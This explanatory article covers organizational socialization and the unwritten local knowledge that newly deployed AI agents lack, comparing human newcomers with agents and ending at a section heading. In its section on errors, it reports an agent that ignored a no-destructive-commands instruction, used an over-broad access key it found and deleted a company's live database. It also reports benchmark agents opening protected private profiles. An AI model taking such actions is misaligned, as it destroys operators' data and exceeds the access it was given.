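# Organizational socialization and the local knowledge that newly deployed AI agents lack

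## What is organizational socialization, and what does an AI agent start without?

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns what it takes to work as an accepted member of an organization. Much of this is local knowledge, which is what an organization's members know about its norms, priorities, people, systems and history, whether or not anyone has written it down. Researchers have studied how newcomers learn in police departments, hospitals, business schools and software companies for decades. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. An agent arrives with very broad training but often with little or no local knowledge.

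Scholars disagree about how much to count as socialization. Edgar Schein (1968), in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, called it "learning the ropes" and limited it to the values, norms and behavior that an organization requires of every new member. *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* quotes a wider definition that he and John Van Maanen published in 1979, which includes "the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role". Learning the job and learning the place are hard to separate, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition. Fisher (1982), in *Identifying the Outcomes of Socialization*, reports that hospital employees in earlier research said they needed some technical skill before co-workers would accept them, and needed that acceptance before co-workers would teach them the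 tricks of the trade.

### A police recruit's first six months

Most accounts divide organizational socialization into three stages. Louis (1979), in *Organizational Entry*, calls them anticipatory socialization, encounter and metamorphosis. In the first, an outsider forms expectations about the job. In the second, the newcomer finds out how the job compares with those expectations, and in the third, the newcomer becomes an insider. Feldman, in *Organizational socialization of hospital employees*, also identified three stages, using interviews and questionnaires with 118 nurses, aides, technologists, tradesmen and clerks.

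Van Maanen (1972), in *Police Socialization*, followed 136 recruits through their first months in a big-city police department that he called Union City. The typical recruit was about 24, had grown up in or near the city and had probably spent some time at college. He had picked up ideas about police work long before he applied. Oklahoma State University's *9.3 Socializing* summarizes the work of the communication scholar Fredric Jablin, who names family, media, peers, school and earlier jobs as the usual sources of such ideas. Applicants then had to pass six selection hurdles, including a civil service examination and a psychiatric one, which often took more than half a year. The men who passed started the job with favorable attitudes toward hard work and expected it to bring rewards.

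Recruits spent the first twelve weeks at the Police Academy, where they studied statutes, first aid, patrol procedure and firearms and took periodic exams on them. They also learned things that no exam covered. Arriving one minute late to class could mean an extra day of work, and classmates shielded one another from the training staff on condition that nobody informed. Recruits then spent six weeks on the street with an experienced patrolman known as the Field Training Officer. One veteran advised forgetting the academy, because "the street's where you'll learn to be a cop". During those weeks, recruits learned that other patrolmen mostly expected them to lie low and stay out of trouble.

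By the sixth month the recruits' attitudes to the job had begun to resemble those of officers with two years' service, though the questionnaire response rate fell from 90% in the first round to 57% in the last. Van Maanen also compared each recruit's final academy rank with his sergeant's rating of his performance on the street and found essentially no correlation (+0.02). The academy may still have taught something useful. The ranks came from exams, and the sergeants' ratings of performance and effort correlated so closely (0.87) that both may mostly reflect a general impression of who fitted in. But fitting in is a large part of socialization, and exam results did not predict it.

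Half a year is a common figure elsewhere too. Louis puts the encounter stage at six to ten months. Fisher cites a finding that new hospital employees felt comfortable with co-workers after 2.7 months but competent at the job only after about six. Ryder Donahue, a software developer, was told on joining Microsoft that getting grounded would take three to six months, thought this was preposterous, and agreed after seven months there. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, a study of eight large Microsoft product groups, describes new developers who often spend weeks or months before making a major contribution. A lack of basic technical skill does not seem to fully explain the delay. In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon watched eight graduates at Microsoft for 85 hours and found that they already knew how to program and write design specifications.

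Fisher asked 35 new nurses how a fully adjusted nurse differs from a brand-new one, and their answers suggest what takes time in adjusting. They mentioned skill and confidence, but also knowing where the supplies are, having a system of their own shortcuts, and knowing each doctor well enough to get what a patient needs. They described an adjusted nurse as someone who asks fewer questions about procedure and more about the particular patient, and who "knows who to ask".

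Newcomers also need time to learn how to interpret events. Louis gives the example of an employee who does not get an expected raise. An insider probably knows whether the whole company has cut its budget or the boss is unhappy, and can check that interpretation with a colleague. A newcomer lacks that history and has no colleague to check with, so they rely on meanings learned elsewhere, such as what "taking initiative" meant at school. Newcomers usually do not realize that there are local meanings to learn, so these are hard to pick up through diligence alone.

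Schein says newcomers learn from official literature, the example of key people, instructions from a boss or trainer, longer-serving peers, and the rewards and punishments that follow when they try something. This learning can happen in odd ways, as it did for Schein himself. In 1956, newly arrived at MIT's Sloan School and nervous about teaching, he asked Douglas McGregor, the colleague who had invited him, for outlines of earlier versions of his course. McGregor politely refused to give him outlines or advice. Schein had a hard term, but he learned that the school expected its faculty to find their own way. The outlines would have helped him teach the course but misled him about what the school expected.

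### What people cannot say and what nobody has written down

This kind of knowledge is usually called tacit knowledge, a term that comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that there are things "we know but cannot tell", which readers mostly remember in its later form, that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and can ride well even if her theory of balancing is entirely wrong.

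In Polanyi's explanation, the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts to do so. If she turned her full attention to those acts, she would fall off. Recognition works the same way. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the student has to learn at the bedside to see them in a patient. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others.

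He did not think the boundary was fixed. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and trainers can use the results. But he denied that such instructions are ever enough. The pupil has to make an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say.

People now use the word more loosely, for any knowledge that its holders use but have not put into words, or cannot. This groups together cases whose differences matter in practice, and the sociologist Harry Collins later sorted them into kinds. Oklahoma State University's textbook gives the example of an office where everyone wears a suit from Monday to Thursday and dresses down on Friday, though the employee manual may never mention it. Anybody there could state this norm in one sentence but hasn't needed to. A text published by the College of Policing, the professional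 body for police in England and Wales, describes police craft as knowledge that officers think cannot be taught and that passes from one to another in stories. Since stories are already in words, somebody could record at least some of this craft.

Some local knowledge is easy to explain, but nobody will put it in the handbook because it involves misconduct. Schein mentions a graduate who joined a cost-cutting group and whose colleagues showed him how to pad his expense account. Schein also thought that some of an organization's subtler values "may not even be well understood by the senior people", in which case asking them to write those values down will not help much.

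Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in documents, rules, databases or code. Local knowledge can be codified or tacit. A company's release checklist is local and codified, its Friday dress habit is local and unwritten, and knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit but not local to any organization. A newcomer that learns mainly by reading can learn the dress habit once someone writes it down, but reading alone is not enough to learn a skill like riding a bicycle.

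### What an agent has when a task begins

An AI agent is built on a language model. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, contain general knowledge of subjects such as programming, accounting, law and office life. They contain local knowledge of a particular company only if the training data included it or someone trained the model further on the company's own material.

The model runs inside a harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to correct a rounding error in its invoices. The harness puts together one long text containing system instructions from the product's developer and perhaps from the company, the request, descriptions of the available tools, and often a context file, which is a standing document such as AGENTS.md written to brief an agent on a project. The model processes this text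 and produces either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a search of the code for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search, appends the result and gives the longer text back to the model, repeating this cycle until the model stops calling tools. Everything has to fit within the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, so on long tasks the harness may drop or summarize earlier steps.

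Some products add agent memory, which consists of records kept outside the model and made available in later sessions. The agent writes these records as notes in a file, or the harness extracts them from past conversations.

| What the agent has | What remains for the next session |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | The same weights, until the developer or the company changes the model |
| System instructions and context files | The same text, until somebody edits it |
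| The request and the conversation | Nothing in the new context, unless the harness saves and reloads it |
| The organization's files | The files, with any changes the agent made; the agent has to open them again |
| Tools | The tools themselves, but not their earlier results unless something saved them |
| Agent memory, where the product has it | The stored records, of which the harness may load only some |

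### The newcomer and the agent side by side

Suppose further that nobody at this company touches the invoicing code in the last two days of a month, because the accountants are closing the books, and that no document mentions this rule. A new developer who hears it once from an alarmed colleague will probably remember it for years. The agent's weights ordinarily do not change while it works, so a rule typed into the conversation lasts only until the session ends, unless the agent or the harness saves it. What they save is typically a written note, so this kind of agent memory is codified knowledge from the start and lacks anything the note leaves out, such as how alarmed the colleague was.

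The developer also has colleagues in a way that the agent mostly does not. Louis recommends that employers encourage lunches with co-workers, buddy systems and informal mentors, all of which let a newcomer learn things without knowing to ask for them. An agent can reach only the people its tools and permissions allow, which may mean just the person who made the request or everyone on a company's chat system. Either way, contact happens through text that someone has to send, not through casual conversation in person.

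An agent can read a handbook of several hundred pages in the time a person needs to read the table of contents. It can read years of tickets and code changes just as quickly, as far as its permissions and context window allow. Some unwritten rules leave traces in these records. For example, the code history may show that nobody changes the invoicing code at the end of the month, but a reader would need a reason to look for that pattern.

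A coding agent can run a test many times and get each result in seconds. But the feedback that teaches a newcomer most about an organization tends to come late and from people, such as a sergeant's rating or an accountant's complaint on the first of the month. By then the agent's session has usually ended, so the feedback changes its later behavior only if someone records it where the agent will find it.

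New employees also have a personal stake in learning the local ways, because they want to keep their pay and their colleagues' respect. Schein thought socialization worked only if the newcomer badly wanted to join or could not easily leave, and he described employers who build loyalty by investing time in people who would then feel guilty about disappointing them. Training can incline an AI agent to finish tasks and follow instructions, but the agent has no probation to pass and no career in the company, so these pressures have no direct counterpart.

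Both agents and people vary in how much they know when they start. Many agents deployed in 2026 keep memory, and many more start with a context file or a search tool that covers the company's documents. Among people, Schein observed that socialization happens again each time someone changes department or rank, and such a person already knows many of their colleagues. An agent's starting knowledge can vary even within one company, because memory is often tied to a single user or project. An agent with months of notes from one team may start its first task for another team with none of them.

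## Which kinds of local knowledge can an agent get from text?

An AI agent gets nearly all its local knowledge from text. How much it can learn this way depends on what there is to learn about an organization. In *Organizational Socialization: Its Content and Consequences*, Chao, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994) divided this into six domains: performance proficiency (knowing how to do the job), people (getting along with colleagues and winning their acceptance), politics (who has influence and how things really get done), language (including local jargon and abbreviations), organizational goals and values, and history.

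The domains came from earlier theories of socialization, including Schein's and Feldman's. Chao and colleagues turned them into a questionnaire of 34 statements, such as "I am familiar with the history of my organization". They tested the six domains on data from 594 full-time professionals using factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and the results supported all six. Answers also differed in every domain between people who had kept the same job, people who had changed jobs within their organization, and people who had moved to a new organization.

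Haueter, Macan and Winter (2003), in *Measurement of newcomer socialization*, thought the questionnaire combined things that researchers should measure separately. Its history questions cover both the whole organization and the respondent's own department, and a person can easily know about one and not the other. Its performance questions combine understanding the job with doing it well. It also has few questions about how colleagues expect a newcomer to behave, so their replacement includes a question on whether people understand "how to act to fit in with what the organization values and believes".

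Both questionnaires rely on self-reports. That is a reasonable way to survey employees but would be a poor way to test an agent, because a language model that has read the mission statement can easily write that it understands the organization's goals. Its behavior in a situation the mission statement doesn't cover is much better evidence of whether it understands them.

To study where newcomers get this knowledge, Ostroff and Kozlowski (1992), in *Organizational Socialization as a Learning Process*, surveyed 151 of them at various employers about 17 weeks after they started work and again some months later. Newcomers relied on some sources more than others, and some sources helped more than others. How well newcomers settled in was related to what they learned from supervisors and co-workers and to how well they had mastered their task and role. *Socialization content and adjustment outcome*,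 a three-wave survey of Chinese employees in their first seven months at work, found that the faster newcomers learned a task, the faster their performance improved. This may partly reflect the problem Haueter and colleagues described, since people often judge how well they have learned a task by how well they are doing it.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Somebody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited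 or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Another scientist said he had told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

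The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that received this advice found the machining impossible. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

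Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a similar problem with a laser's capacitor, which was the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode was then long and had too much inductance for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, because the group did it that way. This kept the lead short, whether or not anyone understood why that mattered.

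Collins did not rule out that a document could have been enough. He chose a new field, in which scientists would not have picked up much of the tacit knowledge during their training, and he thought the early articles were mostly claims to have been first. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to build a laser from it began by phoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

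### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as he puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that you need it. He thinks a lot of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group. Chicago Reference's page for the book gives the rules of language and knowing how to ride a bicycle through traffic as examples.

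Collins thinks people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". Most real activities involve all three. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but he argues that it cannot judge whether an imperfect loaf is good enough, because that depends on what people in the society will accept.

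The rule from the earlier example, that nobody touches the invoicing code at the end of the month, is relational, and one sentence in a context file would pass it on, but somebody has to write that sentence. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists several reasons why people don't pass on what they know. They may want to conceal it. They and the learner may be paying attention to different things, so that one doesn't think to mention it and the other doesn't know to ask. They may need to point at something because words and diagrams won't convey it. Or they may not have noticed the habit they would need to describe.

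His case was a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which no Western laboratory matched for about twenty years. A Glasgow group did so in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian colleague. The group's leader said of working beside him that "you hardly needed to exchange words". An agent that reads only finished reports misses what the group learned by working with him, though recordings of people at work might supply some of it.

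### The six domains in an office

The table applies both schemes to an agent in an ordinary office, with access to the organization's documents, tickets, chat and code.

| Domain | Where text exists | What it usually lacks | What would show that an agent had learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance proficiency | Manuals, tickets, past code changes, review comments | Relational: steps too familiar to mention. Somatic: the feel of any manual work. Collective: how good is good enough | Experienced staff correct its work no more often than a colleague's |
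| People | Staff directory, code authorship, chat | Relational: who is overworked, who has fallen out with whom. Collective: how blunt one can be | It words a difficult message in a way the recipient's colleagues would approve |
| Politics | Minutes, email threads, reversed decisions | Relational: what people deliberately keep out of writing. Collective: when to press a point and when to drop it | It predicts who will object to a new proposal, and why |
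| Language | Glossaries, chat, names in the code | Relational: abbreviations nobody defines. Collective: whether "urgent" means today or this month | It reads new messages as insiders do |
| Goals and values | Mission statement, policies, plans | Relational: priorities agreed in conversation. Collective: which goal gives way when two conflict | It makes the same trade-offs as long-serving staff in cases no policy covers |
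| History | Code history, incident reports, old tickets | Relational: the reasons for decisions, and attempts that nobody recorded | It can explain an odd rule and notices when the reason for it has gone |

Language is probably the easiest domain for an agent to learn from text, because the chat itself shows how people use it. Politics is likely to be the hardest, since people have good reasons not to write it down. History is harder to learn from text than it looks. Code history usually shows exactly what changed and when, but the reason may have come up only in a meeting, and the agent can't recover it by reading if nobody wrote it down.

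Somatic knowledge hardly appears in the table because office work done through software requires little physical skill. Most of the gaps are relational, and an organization could fill many of them by writing more down. The collective gaps are harder to fill, and people disagree about whether text can fill them at all.

### Does an agent have to be a member?

The best case that text leaves out some local knowledge comes from Collins's work on gravitational wave physics. He sent a small group of physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it "professionally done", but they chose not to follow it up. Collins and Thorne list the reasons, which include never having heard of the journal or the author and recognizing a type of argument whose time had passed. They say physicists learn to judge papers this way as apprentices, mostly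 through conversation in small groups closed to outsiders. Little of that conversation gets written down until the matter is settled, and by then the group is discussing something new.

On this view, a longer document would not help either. Collins points out that a list of every past use of the symbol *x* in algebra would not tell a student how to use it in the next equation. Children first learn how to apply what they know to new cases from their families, which describe the world to them consistently. Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that language models have nothing equivalent, because they learn from an internet where mainstream and fringe views appear side by side.

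In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested 20 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should then switch boxes to have the best chance of winning a car. In the variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 chatbots advised switching without considering that a survivor might prefer the goat. The researchers kept answers from ten people, all of whom considered that possibility.

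This is weak evidence about collective knowledge. Nobody has to belong to a particular group to know that goats give milk, and the chatbots had surely read it many times. They seem to have recognized a famous puzzle and given its usual answer, a habit Collins and Thorne themselves discuss. Collins and Thorne also expected later models to handle the question once people had written about it.

The best reply to Collins starts from his own favorite example, speaking one's native language. His sapphire paper used it to illustrate abilities that pass on only through "apprenticeship and unconscious emulation". Language models later learned to write fluently from text, without anyone stating the rules. Collins accepts that this "works brilliantly" for fluent English because, he explains, nearly everyone whose writing the models learn from is fluent. So at least one kind of collective tacit knowledge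 can be learned from text, and the question is which other kinds can be.

Collins's theory of expertise also supports the opposing view. He holds that "language contains practice", meaning that someone immersed deeply enough in a group's talk can understand its work without doing it. He learned a great deal about gravitational waves without becoming a physicist, over 45 years among the physicists who study them.

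Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition concerns the internal structure that causes and explains a system's behavior. A model could meet it and still lack the understanding that Collins cares about, which comes from sharing in a group's life.

Workplaces are also more favorable to the agent than physics is. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as continuing a conversation, provided the people already know each other face to face. Many organizations now hold much of this conversation in chat, and an agent with permission to read it is closer to the insiders' talk than a model trained on journal articles. Collins and Thorne accept that speech could one day supply more of the missing knowledge, but they worry about feeding models speech from everywhere,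 without the boundaries scientists keep around their groups. An organization's chat already has such a boundary.

Models can learn fluent English from text because there is an enormous amount of it in which almost everyone follows the same rules. A team of eight, however, may have dealt with an angry client only twice, once by phone. An agent that reads about the other occasion may draw the wrong lesson from it, and the team's practice may have changed since.

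Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that agents do not become socialized into roles. An agent reviews other agents' work because its prompt, permissions and validation rules make it do so, without belonging to any profession. This suggests that an agent can often act as a member of a profession would without being one. But a prompt covers only what its author thought of, whereas a human member who misjudges a new situation usually finds out from a colleague's reaction.

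Collins's Imitation Game could test this disagreement. In the game, a judge from some group questions a real member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. An organization could have a long-serving employee question an agent and a colleague about situations that no document covers. If the agent had read two years of chat and the employee could not tell it from the colleague, it would be hard to maintain that only members can have this knowledge.

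## What errors do agents make when they lack local knowledge?

When an agent makes a mistake at work, it may have lacked a fact that everyone around it knew, or it may have done the job badly. Writing more down helps only in the first case.

### Misjudging documents and people

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, gives the most detailed description so far of an agent working among colleagues. The agent, called Team Agent, joined more than 20 teams over five months. It had its own account, as an employee would, and took part in team chats, shared documents and bug tracking. It could act without being asked, and it posted more than 11,000 responses. The paper does not name the underlying model. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

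Several errors involved misjudging which documents were current or authoritative. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and it cited old or speculative notes "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions, where a colleague would have known which files were only snapshots of an earlier stage. Developers on one team found a pile of notifications one morning because the agent had left comments wherever one document didn't match another.

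This kind of error has contributed to at least one outage. In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent incidents on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon disputes this broader account.

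Other errors were about who should see what. One participant left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was looking good and that they would see it soon. Team Agent then posted the link. It had permission to open the file, and nobody had told it that the poster wasn't ready to show. Tagging the file #NoAgent would have kept the agent from reading it, but the owner would have had to foresee the problem.

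Team Agent also tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs. People there don't bring individual bugs to a vice president. An organization chart shows who the vice president is, but it doesn't usually include that norm.

The agent also misread conversations. When colleagues were sharing views in a lively discussion, it offered to set up a meeting between them, as if they had fallen out, and somebody had to decline a meeting that neither side wanted. It took a sarcastic joke literally and sent a private message objecting to the tone. An agent may easily pick up a team's jargon from its chat, but tone seems harder. The agent's messages could also mislead people. One participant said that when the agent reacted to a call for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent.

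Missing local knowledge only partly explains these errors. The developers had built Team Agent to move derailing conversations out of group chats and to flag departures from earlier decisions, so it was primed to find conflict and contradiction. The same design worked well in a channel of 1,500 people, where the agent nudged two users who were dominating the discussion into a side thread.

The interviews also can't show how often these errors happened, because the researchers asked participants to recall a time when the agent had a negative effect and relied on their accounts. They studied a single company, whose employees were already keen to experiment with AI, and did not compare the agent with a human newcomer. People find some of these judgments hard too. One participant said even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the team.

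### Breaking limits that nobody stated

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines underspecification, which occurs when a request lacks information needed to do what the requester wants. The experiment measured how much missing information matters by removing it from 48 office and computing tasks and leaving the rest of each task unchanged.

Each task has a full version that states the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) and the constraints (what the agent must not do). Each of six other versions makes one of these three vague or leaves it out. The researchers tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They ran every version three times in each of the 20 model-harness pairings, for a total of 20,160 runs.

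A run succeeded only if it passed separate checks for completion (whether the agent did the work) and compliance (whether it stayed within the constraints). The last column of the table shows the estimated success if someone had answered the agents' requests for clarification.

| Information given | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
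| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was vague or missing, completion fell by an average of 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in context also left most work unfinished, and they required the most effort. Agents used about 67,000 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the 107,000 needed with full information, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. Gaps in constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0.

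This difference matters because organizations usually notice unfinished work. If an agent corrects the rounding error in the invoices on the 30th of the month, the correction may work perfectly, and the person who asked for it has no reason to suspect a problem until the accountants complain.

Huang and colleagues scored every version against the constraints in the full version, including those the agent had never seen, so the 73-point fall does not mean that agents willfully broke rules. In one task, an agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private information. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that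 does so fails the compliance check.

A conscientious new employee would probably fail this test too. The agents' good behavior depended heavily on being told the rule, and in the full versions, where they had it, they complied 98.7% of the time. The result is weaker evidence of how they would behave in an organization where a rule is unwritten but nobody is inviting them to break it.

Answers to the agents' questions would have helped most with gaps in goals and least with gaps in constraints. Nobody answered the agents' requests during the experiment, so the researchers estimated the value of an answer. They took each run in which the agent asked for information or permission and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. Estimated success rose by about 15 points for gaps in goals and 8 for gaps in context, but only 3 for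 gaps in constraints. Compliance in the last group would still have been just 30.1%, largely because agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear. The estimate is generous because it assumes that any question would get all the missing information. An agent that asks only which time zone to use would not normally learn that a file is off limits.

Success with full information was also a poor predictor of success without it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on the full versions, but ranked fourth and fifth by average success rate across the six versions with gaps. An organization that picks an agent by its score on fully specified tasks could therefore pick the wrong one for work in which people leave out information.

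Stating a limit doesn't always work either. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, with instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials.

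In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent found an access key on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a command deleting the storage volume that held the live data. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, though Techzine reports that its intended use was much narrower. Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the volume immediately. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but commands sent directly by software took effect without a delay. Railway recovered the data and has since added the delay to those commands.

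The agent may not have known what the key was for or that a business depended on that volume. Abdelwahab emphasizes the second gap, arguing that agents often don't grasp the difference between staging and production (the live system), which any engineer would. Better local knowledge might have prevented the deletion, but so would ordinary caution. A competent stranger who knew neither fact would have checked what the volume contained before deleting it, and the agent also had an instruction that covered the case.

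### Falling short of a project's standards

Software projects are a good place to study less dramatic errors, because experienced members review each proposed change, known as a pull request, before accepting it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 wrote them as attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether a change fixes a real problem from a project's past.

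Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who were not told which changes came from AI, accepted 68% of the human ones. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

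The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed to fix the problem or had bugs, some broke code elsewhere in the project, and others had poor code quality, such as being too long-winded or not following the project's standards. Knowing the project's customs would seldom have helped when a change didn't fix the problem. METR's quality category includes working changes that ignored the project's conventions, but it combines them with general bad style, so it can't be used to count the rejections that came from missing local knowledge alone.

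The differences between models suggest that some of the quality problems came from a lack of skill. Claude 4 Opus failed the automated tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its additional passes were rejected for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality, even though it had the same tasks and projects to read and no extra briefing from the maintainers. It may have written better code in general or been better at picking up a project's conventions from the surrounding code.

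In the human baseline, the maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so even insiders don't apply one fixed standard. METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback.

In 2025, METR suggested that missing local knowledge was limiting AI's usefulness in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but believed that it had made them faster.

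The researchers considered 21 explanations and found some evidence for five. One was "implicit repository context", the undocumented knowledge of the code that the developers had and the AI lacked. One developer said that AI often acted like a new contributor to the project. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, which was hard to explain to the model. The evidence for this explanation came from developers' own accounts, and the trial did not separate its effect from that of other factors, such as project size or the unreliability of the AI tools.

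The slowdown is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment did not test whether the newer tools had more of the undocumented knowledge or were useful without it.

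### Telling missing knowledge from missing skill

The clearest way to test whether missing knowledge caused an error is to give the agent the missing fact and run the same task again. If the error disappears, the agent had the skill but lacked the knowledge. Huang and colleagues use this test when they compare full and incomplete versions. If the error remains, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the database despite having an instruction, more briefing is unlikely to be enough.

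When a task can't be repeated, particularly after an accident, a useful substitute is to ask whether a competent stranger with the same information would have made the same mistake. Such a person might well have cited the outdated notes or posted the link to the poster. Another sign of missing local knowledge is that the mistake bothers insiders, while outsiders see nothing wrong and automated tests pass. A third is that stronger models make the mistake as often as weaker ones. When Huang and colleagues left out the constraints, none of the 20 pairings succeeded even once.

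The table sorts the errors by what the agent got wrong. The last column lists circumstances in which the same error would point to a lack of skill or care instead.

| Error | Example | What the agent needed to know | When to suspect skill instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating old or tentative text as settled | Team Agent's stale notes, Amazon's wiki | Which documents people still rely on | The document says that it is a draft or out of date |
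| Sharing with the wrong audience | The unfinished poster | Who may see the work, and when | The owner had asked the agent to keep it private |
| Involving the wrong person | The vice president and the 16 bugs | Who handles this kind of problem | A list the agent had read names the right person |
| Misreading a conversation | A debate taken for a conflict | How this team normally talks | Any outsider would have understood the exchange |
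| Crossing a limit | The profiles in the meeting task | What is off limits, and why | The instructions state the limit, as at PocketOS |
| Missing the local standard | Working code that maintainers reject | The project's conventions | The code is faulty, or a guide the agent had read covers the point |

An agent's general ability can make these errors harder to anticipate. One participant in Qadri and colleagues' study said that agents can be great at debugging and still "get all the social norms wrong", a combination that people rarely show. A colleague who can find an obscure bug has usually worked at the company long enough to know whom to tell about it. An agent may find the bug on its first day, so its skill is not evidence that it knows whom to tell.

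## Should agents be set up alike or one by one?

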